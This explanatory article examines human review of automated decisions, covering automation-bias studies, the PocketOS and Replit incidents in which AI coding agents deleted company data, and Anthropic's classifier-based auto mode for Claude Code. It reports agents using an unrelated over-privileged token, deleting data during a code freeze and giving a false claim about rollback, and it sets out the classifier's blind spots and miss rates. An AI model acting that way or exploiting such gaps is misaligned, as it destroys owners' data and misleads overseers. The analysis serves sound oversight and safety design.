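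This treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which is wrong for most irreversible actions. If a wrong action does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and the reviewer can only refuse, the limit rises from about 1% to about 51%, leaving aside the reviewer's time. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against a human veto over irreversible actions than against letting people change a machine's decisions in either direction. A veto still prevents no errors if the reviewer approves everything.

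### Experiments with chatbots

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate today's language models, but newer ones have also found that people accept wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the advice.

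Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

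The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use of AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them in about 90% of cases. In this test, a human decision would have removed little of the discrimination that human oversight is supposed to prevent.

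These experiments planted the errors, so they cannot show how often reviewers would let real ones through. They also used older or simulated AI. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

Reviewers can catch errors when they have information of their own, like the officers who dismissed false missile alarms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made it display wrong scores, and staff overruled many of them, according to a 2020 evaluation by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues. Green cites this evaluation as an exception to the general pattern. The staff had heard the callers' allegations and could look up the family's records.

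### The moral crumple zone

Another danger of nominal human control is that the operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The police chief later blamed the investigators, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But, as Green points out, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so investigators had to reject almost all of its matches. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but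 he holds the chief and the suppliers mainly responsible because they chose to use such a system.

A person who deserves some of the blame for an accident can also be blamed for other people's failures. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. She had been inattentive, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that usually drove itself well, and federal investigators criticized how little the company did to check that its operators paid attention.

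The AI Act directs its fines at the organizations that provide and use AI, not at individual reviewers, but an employer could still dismiss a reviewer for missing an error that hardly anyone would have caught. Such a dismissal would be harder to defend if employers had to measure beforehand what share of planted errors their reviewers catch. If reviewers miss 60% on average, management knows that the review is weak and is responsible for relying on it.

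### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

Defenders of human decisions can accept all this evidence and still want a person to decide, partly for the sake of accountability. A judge or official can explain a decision, face questions about it and lose their position for a bad one. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act and fairness, includes accountability among the ways human oversight is supposed to make AI fairer. But this argument works only if the person really controls the outcome. Otherwise it is better to hold the organization liable for whatever its system does, which gives victims someone to sue and managers a reason to improve the system.

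Another reason is the right to be heard. An applicant may have a good explanation for a missed payment that the credit model's designers never considered. Even if the application is still refused, the applicant has had a chance to persuade someone who could have approved it. An error rate doesn't measure the value of that chance. Courts hear defendants whose guilt seems obvious because a procedure can produce the right result and still be unfair to the person it affects.

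People also appeal to dignity, arguing that it is degrading to be sorted by a machine that cannot understand what losing a job or a child means. Green cites research finding that people often consider algorithmic evaluation dehumanizing. In a democracy such feelings should carry some weight, though they do not settle what the law should be. A weaker version of the argument requires only that somebody consider the individual case rather than a category of similar people.

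Requiring a human decision for these reasons leads to more wrong decisions when the machine is more accurate. Suppose a machine wrongly refuses a benefit to 2% of applicants and officials wrongly refuse it to 4%. If officials decide 100,000 applications, 2,000 more people go without money they were entitled to, and they might reasonably prefer the machine. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has therefore argued for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a general right to a human one.

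A compromise is to let the machine decide and give everyone who objects a real hearing with a person. This provides most of what the right to be heard requires and keeps the machine's accuracy for everyone else. It works only if the decision can be reversed, so when an agency is about to deport someone or take away a child, the hearing has to come first.

Courts can invoke human judgment while giving it little role, as in the criminal case State of Wisconsin v. Loomis. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it may not change any sentence, and that a score that does change sentences must be good enough for that purpose, even if judges keep their discretion.

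Most of these arguments rest on a person's dignity or right to a hearing, so they do not apply when an AI agent proposes to delete a database. The owner still has a right to decide what happens to their property, even if the agent would usually choose better. The agent can respect that right by asking permission or by following an advance rule that the owner understands and has freely accepted. Requiring separate approval for each such action therefore has to be justified mainly by the errors it prevents.

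### Time, information and authority

A reviewer needs enough time to form an opinion. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine procedures. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were at most approving a rule in batches. It would have been more honest to evaluate the process as a rule set in advance.

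The time needed for a review varies from case to case. A company can measure how long a careful person needs to judge a case without the machine and divide the working day by that time. If it takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can handle at most 40 cases in eight hours without a break. If the company assigns 400, most will receive no real review, so it should at least choose which ones do.

The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the machine, such as the applicant's documents or a conversation with the applicant. Policymakers often ask for explanations of the algorithm's output instead, but several experiments that Green cites found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Having reviewers write down a preliminary decision before they see the machine's seems to help. This takes longer and so reduces the saving from automation, which is probably why few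 companies do it for routine cases.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority means that overseers can refuse without suffering for it, and formal authority may not be enough. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for certain overrides. This may prevent careless overrides, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a conversation with a supervisor, tired staff will agree. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would make the effort more equal.

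An organization can test whether these conditions are enough by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 80 of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The organization should also count how many correct decisions the reviewers change. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody must remove any that get through before they affect anyone. Planting errors regularly also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking, because they keep encountering errors. The same method can measure how well people judge an AI agent's approval prompts.

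## AI coding agents that deleted company data

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or approved the command, so the outcome did not depend on a human reviewer's judgment.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the main events but not on who was to blame.

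### Nine seconds

PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk where Railway stores a customer's data.

To do this the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used the token to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and Railway's system deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production data that customers were using, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same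 place. Crane says it took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to step in.

Neither account explains how an agent working on a task in the staging environment came to delete a production volume. The agent may have picked the wrong volume, or the two environments may have shared a volume.

Crane complains that every Railway token is all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make this choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly right, because these limits restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token for managing domains in the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

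The agent also had written rules, including one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so, read literally, the rule did not cover a request to a cloud provider. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy a production environment. It isn't clear why they did not stop this one. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have commented before Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

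### What PocketOS got back

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to pick up cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and he spent the Saturday helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

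Many people read only this version. An early Tom's Hardware article (2026) reported that the deletion wiped out months of data, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the lost reservations without mentioning any recovery. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The monitor labels the summary AI-generated, and the 30-hour figure looks like a misreading of the time between the deletion and Crane's post.

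Railway restored the data on the Sunday. In the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes", and Cooper confirmed this. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" again. Crane did not say "all" in his quoted statements, but he reported no remaining gap and said he was still "extremely bullish on AI". He had publicly attacked Railway only a day earlier, so his confirmation is good evidence that the recovery was complete or nearly so. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption and emergency work.

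Railway recovered the data from its "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. The recovery took half an hour but did not begin until about two days after the deletion, although Crane had publicly contacted Cooper within ten minutes.

Another Railway customer may have been less fortunate. In *Postgress volume lost*, an April 13 post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread later closed automatically with no sign of a recovery. If Railway already kept disaster backups of every volume, as it now says it does, this data may have been recoverable too. Customers sometimes need to reach the right person to get deleted data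 back, and few can do so by writing a post that millions of people read.

### Replit, July 2025

The best-known earlier case involved Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. He was building an application with Replit's agent, which lets people create software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything. Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

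The agent had run a command that developers commonly use to update a database's structure. This would have done little harm in a test database, but Replit used the same database for testing and for the published application, which Lemkin had not realized. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the application was a demonstration, but the data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

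The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, but he tried anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduces.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the data. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Crane called this a confession, and most press coverage repeated the word. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked".

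A language model asked why it took an action generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which in Crane's case included the rules, the command and its result. That answer may not reflect what led to the command. Programmers discussing the case on Hacker News, a technology forum, raised the same objection. Parts of the agent's answer can be checked against other evidence: the command was sent, Crane had not requested it, and the rules existed. But the only support for the agent's statement that it guessed is that a person in its place might have done so.

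The agent's false claim that Replit's rollback would not work is a more practical reason for caution. Lemkin could test this claim, but if he had believed it, he would have given up data that he could still recover. After a deletion, the owner should therefore stop the agent and ask the provider what copies exist.

### Why the deletions were hard to undo

Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could undo the deletion. The API, which agents were most likely to use, had the weakest protection because it had no such delay. Railway had built it for scripts that engineers write and test beforehand, and according to Abdelwahab, it handled the agent's request as it would have handled a script's.

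The customer's backups offered no protection because deleting the volume also deleted them. Railway's documentation, *Backups*, still includes the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Such backups help when a program corrupts some records or a developer wants yesterday's version, but not when the whole volume is deleted.

A later case shows that data can be lost even when the volume survives. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's forum, docrocket-mad reported that a command run inside the database had erased a business's booking, customer and financial records. It isn't clear whether a person or an agent ran it. The customer asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received, but was told that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, and here the volume was intact and the database had correctly carried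 out a command to delete its contents. The customer kept trying to reconstruct the data from the database's log of changes.

| Case | Who gave the command | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | AI agent | Separate test and live databases | Rollback worked |
| antjanlaban, April 13, 2026 | The customer | Delay before an API deletion | Railway called the loss permanent |
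| PocketOS, April 24, 2026 | AI agent | The same delay, ordinary backups stored elsewhere, a token limited to its task | Data recovered after about two days |
| docrocket-mad, 2026 | Unclear | A backup made by the customer | No recovery by Railway |

The customer who lost data on April 13 made much the same mistake as the agent eleven days later. Agents may make such mistakes more or less often than engineers, but in this system both mistakes had equally severe consequences.

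### Making deletion reversible

After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions, and it now also delays deleting the backups. Replit separated its development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so changes there don't directly alter live data.

Delays and separate backups don't make an agent less likely to issue a wrong command. They reduce the loss L when it does, which raises the delegation threshold c/(hL). Take the earlier example, in which a review costs $2, a wrong deletion loses $100,000 and the reviewer catches half of the wrong deletions. The threshold was 4 in 100,000. Now add a 48-hour delay, and suppose that somebody notices 95% of wrong deletions in time and that undoing one costs $500. The average loss falls to

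0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,475,

and the threshold rises to about 7 in 10,000. Suppose there is also a backup at another site, which works 95% of the time and costs $2,000 to restore, including a day's lost data. The average loss then falls to $820, and the threshold is about 1 in 200.

An owner can also check these figures much more easily than the agent's error rate. Showing that an agent errs less than 4 times in 100,000 takes 75,000 trials without an error, while an owner can test a backup in an afternoon. Monthly tests will usually reveal a broken backup before the owner needs it.

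The calculation assumes that the delay and the backup fail independently. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the data and its ordinary backups, so those backups gave no protection. Several people on Hacker News cited the "3-2-1" rule, under which a company keeps three copies of its data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. For an agent, the login matters as much as the location, because a distant backup is of little use if the token that deletes the database can delete the backup too.

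A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers depended on the data. But the agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, and at a company that closed for the weekend, a 48-hour delay would have run out before anyone returned on Monday. For data that people use once a year, even a month may be too short. Longer delays require more storage, and a company that must erase personal data on request can't keep it in a deletion queue indefinitely.

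Narrow credentials limit the damage by reducing what a wrong command can reach. If the only token within the agent's reach had been limited to changing domains, the agent could have broken the company's web addresses, but someone could have repaired them. Railway now recommends that agents connect through a dedicated server, where the user chooses which projects the agent can access and no long-lived token is stored in a file. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

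Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, would not meet that requirement, because an agent that can send the delete command can also send the name. One programmer on Hacker News remarked that if the API had returned an "Are you sure?" prompt, the agent would have answered yes. Another had built systems that first list what a command would delete and issue a random code, which the user must return to carry out the deletion. The code is valid only for that operation, so nobody can approve one deletion and get another. But an agent could return the code itself unless the code is sent somewhere the agent can't read, such as a person's phone.

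Such a confirmation is a final human decision, and it reduces wrong deletions if the person on the phone catches some of them. It would also be a nuisance for the many temporary databases that software creates and deletes every day. According to a commenter, Amazon's cloud service has a compromise that lets owners protect chosen resources, which then can't be deleted until someone switches the protection off. This stops an agent only if its credentials don't let it change the setting.

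None of these measures helps much once information has left the company. A system can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, but once someone outside has read a customer list, the disclosure can't be undone. The owner therefore has to limit what the agent can read and send, or stop the wrong action in advance.

### How many agent actions are irreversible

If irreversible actions are rare, people can review those and leave the rest to the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most useful measurement of how often they occur. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single step in which a model uses a tool, for example to edit a file, search a database or send a message.

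To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude examine the calls instead of reading them themselves. Claude looked at each call along with its context, such as the instructions and the earlier conversation. It rated risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and judged whether the action was reversible, whether a human was involved and whether there were safeguards such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. The researchers give the example of an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way.

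Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and 0.8% are irreversible. At two minutes each, one person could review those 80 calls in under three hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 40 people. If the agents acted without review and got 4 in 100,000 irreversible actions wrong, the company could expect slightly more than one such error a year.

The 0.8% figure is uncertain because so few actions were labelled irreversible that a small rate of misclassification could change it substantially. If Claude had wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000 actions in that category. Labelling an irreversible action as reversible is more dangerous. The command that deleted PocketOS's data came from a task in a test environment, and a model given only the task and the command might well have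 classed it as reversible. Whether it was reversible depended on where Railway kept the backups, which the conversation did not show. Proposals to score actions by how hard they are to undo face the same difficulty.

The sample covers one company's models. It counts steps rather than tasks, so it gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic could not always tell real work from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later. In manual checks, Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. That figure also covers all calls, and the share for irreversible ones may be higher or lower.

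Irreversible actions are not always harmful. Most emails to customers are presumably correct, and a wrong one usually requires only an apology. The 0.8% figure measures exposure, so a company would still need to know how often those actions go wrong and how much harm each mistake does.

### Why incident reports give no error rate

Crane lists other times Cursor's agent reportedly deleted things against instructions, including a user's dissertation, and concludes that there is a pattern. The reports show that written instructions alone don't reliably prevent deletions, but the error rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has published how many deletions agents carried out correctly.

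The count of wrong deletions is also unreliable. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about losing customers' data, while a founder with a dramatic story and a quotable confession can reach millions of readers. Several outlets then report the same event, some of them before the facts are clear. We also can't tell from these reports whether agents are worse than people, because people's mistakes can go unreported. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13 got one forum reply and no news coverage.

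Cloud providers could better estimate how often deletions are mistakes by using records they probably already have. Now that Railway delays every volume deletion, it could count how many deletions customers undo within 48 hours. If they undid 20 of 100,000, the rate of noticed mistakes would be about 2 in 10,000. This figure would be approximate because some customers would undo a deletion after changing their minds, and others would notice a mistake too late to undo it. Railway could also compare the rates for agents that connect through its dedicated server and people who use the dashboard, if it accounted for differences in what the two groups delete.

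## Human approval and automatic checks compared in a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in a programmer's terminal or code editor, where it can change files, run commands and contact other services. PocketOS lost its database when a Claude model in another company's editor ran a command that nobody had approved. At that time, Claude Code would have asked for approval first by default. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the default as a request for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

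Such a request, called an approval prompt, shows the user one action and waits for a yes or a no, so the answer is a final human decision in the strict sense. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions instead of the user. Anthropic defended the change with an experiment that showed the same dangerous commands to people and to the model. The experiment measured the catch rate h, which the earlier calculations had to assume.

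### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate largely to approval fatigue: people who see too many prompts stop reading them. The rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests and still stopped nine in ten dangerous actions in a test.

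Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) summarizes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

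People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of single actions. Someone who rejects a plan may just want the work done another way, so the 39% is not a catch rate. But it does suggest that people read a proposal when it comes once per task and describes something they have an opinion about.

### What auto mode allows, checks and blocks

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in auto mode runs some actions without any check, mainly reading files, editing most files in the project folder, and running specific commands that the user has approved in advance. It suspends broad approval rules, such as "allow any Python program", while auto mode is on. Anthropic leaves edits unchecked because programmers can review them through version control, though version control can restore only what the programmer has saved there.

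Nearly everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. That includes most shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. By default the classifier should block, among other things,

- irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session;
- mass deletion in cloud storage;
- changes to a live production system;
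- deletion of a database or similar resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name;
- transfer of sensitive data to outsiders.

The classifier also compares each action with what the user asked for. A request to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code) does not authorize the agent to delete the copies on a shared server. A user can usually lift a block by agreeing to the action, but has to name both the action and its target. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request.

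The classifier judges this from the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot mislead it. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted text. It therefore sometimes lacks a fact it needs. For example, if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

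When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually tries another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Commands that would delete the user's home folder or the whole disk normally skip the classifier. In the terminal, they go straight to the user, who has two minutes to respond before Claude Code refuses the command. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no verdict. Treating silence as a refusal is sensible for an irreversible action, as long as waiting does little harm.

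Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. It has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to a November 12 check reported in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

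Auto mode applies rules set in advance, as a rocket's destruct system does, but its classifier interprets rules written in ordinary English instead of comparing measurements with fixed limits. It can therefore handle commands that nobody anticipated, and it can also misjudge commands the rules were written to cover.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

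The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

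If a human reviewer and the classifier both had to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, which is fewer than one might expect even from inattentive reviewers. If they had been equally likely to spot every command, they would have refused about 16, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Presumably, commands that the classifier rated as harmless often looked harmless to people too, just as separately written versions of aircraft software often fail on the same inputs.

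The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and sells the product that benefits from it. It also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since it says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A vendor collected the testers' responses, which reduces the risk of bias, but nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the experiment.

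The testers were paid to work on a practice project and had nothing to lose, so they may well have been less attentive than a programmer who sees a command that would delete their employer's customer records. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The true rate for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier.

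The choice of commands matters more for the classifier's figure. They were clearly dangerous, and each replaced a prompt for ordinary work. A classifier that flags actions the user never requested should do well on this test. Real mistakes tend to be closer to the task, like deleting a volume while trying to fix a credential. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, the classifier's 89% would depend mostly on those 20, however many testers saw them.

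The study also does not report false alarm rates, which matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Separately, in March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions that Anthropic's employees had carried out in normal use. There is no comparable figure for the testers.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent did something as serious as deleting rows from a production database, without the user's explicit request, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

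Anthropic's percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's percentages, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many sessions of each kind it flagged. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. The experiment is better evidence because the people and the classifier reviewed the same commands.

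### The classifier's misses on harder cases

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in its employees' sessions. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%, and includes the 11% miss rate in the August study.

Those 52 cases show how a designer accepts more of one kind of error to reduce the other, as with a defibrillator. The classifier's quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders those flags. The first stage alone would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions but block 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% but lets more dangerous actions through.

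The second stage is worthwhile only if dangerous actions are rare enough. If a wrongful block costs $1 in lost time and a wrong action costs $100,000, fewer than about 1 action in 130,000 must be dangerous. If a wrong action costs $1,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,300. The best argument for the second stage is that users would probably turn the checks off if they were blocked every dozen actions.

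Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that didn't fully specify what the agent was allowed to touch, such as which of several similar jobs to cancel. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of all actions were edits in the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

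Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were deliberately ambiguous, while Anthropic used cases from everyday work. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* adds that another Claude model judged which actions were legitimate, and people checked its verdicts. Even careful judges may disagree about ambiguous requests. The test didn't compare the classifier with human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. Anthropic has since worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find attacks that got through, and has changed the classifier. After the changes, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

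An experiment from October suggests that the main problem is missing information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran agents on 682 tasks where a reasonable request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval. When the harmful action was inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The experiment used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic ships. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses for agents, notes that Anthropic has not released the source code, so outsiders can only test the classifier inside Claude Code.

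Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a system called Caper and kept the same models. Caper first runs each command in a disposable copy of the project and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. The share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. The researchers built Caper themselves, but the explanation for the improvement is convincing. A command called "clean" may delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, and nobody can tell which from the command alone.

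This works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Caper cuts off the network during the trial run, so at PocketOS it would have shown that the agent tried to contact Railway, but not that the request would delete a live database and its backups.

### What a prompt is worth

With the measured catch rate of 13.6%, a $2 review and a $100,000 loss, the delegation threshold c/(hL) is

2 / (0.136 × 100,000) ≈ 1 in 6,800.

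Asking the user is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than about 1 in 6,800 such actions wrong. The threshold was 1 in 25,000 with the assumed catch rate of 50%, and it is 1 in 2,500 for a user who has already answered 50 prompts and catches 5% of errors.

The $2 figure is probably too high for a user who hardly reads the prompt. It covers about two minutes of a programmer's time, while a reflexive click takes perhaps five seconds, or 8 cents. At 8 cents, the prompt is worth showing even if the user catches only 13.6% of errors, provided the error rate is above about 1 in 160,000. But the prompt also stops the agent until somebody answers. If the user has gone to lunch, the lost hour of the agent's work may cost more than the user's time. These delays are why people switch the prompts off.

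An automatic check costs far less than human approval. Wu and colleagues paid about two cents for all the reviews in a task. Even if each command cost two cents to check, a check that catches 89% of errors would be worth its cost when the agent makes more than about 1 error in 4 million commands. Wrongful blocks affect this threshold more than the price does. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each block loses the full $100 gain from the earlier example, the threshold rises to about 1 in 210,000. In practice, the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a block, so the true threshold should be somewhere between the two.

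One could also keep both reviewers by asking the user about everything the classifier allows. In the study, this stopped 6 more commands out of 1,053. At $2 a review, the extra reviews would be worth their cost only if the agent got more than about 1 in 285 actions wrong before any check. The estimate is rough because it depends on six commands, but it explains why Anthropic did not just add the classifier to the existing prompts.

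### Why Anthropic still wants people to review production changes

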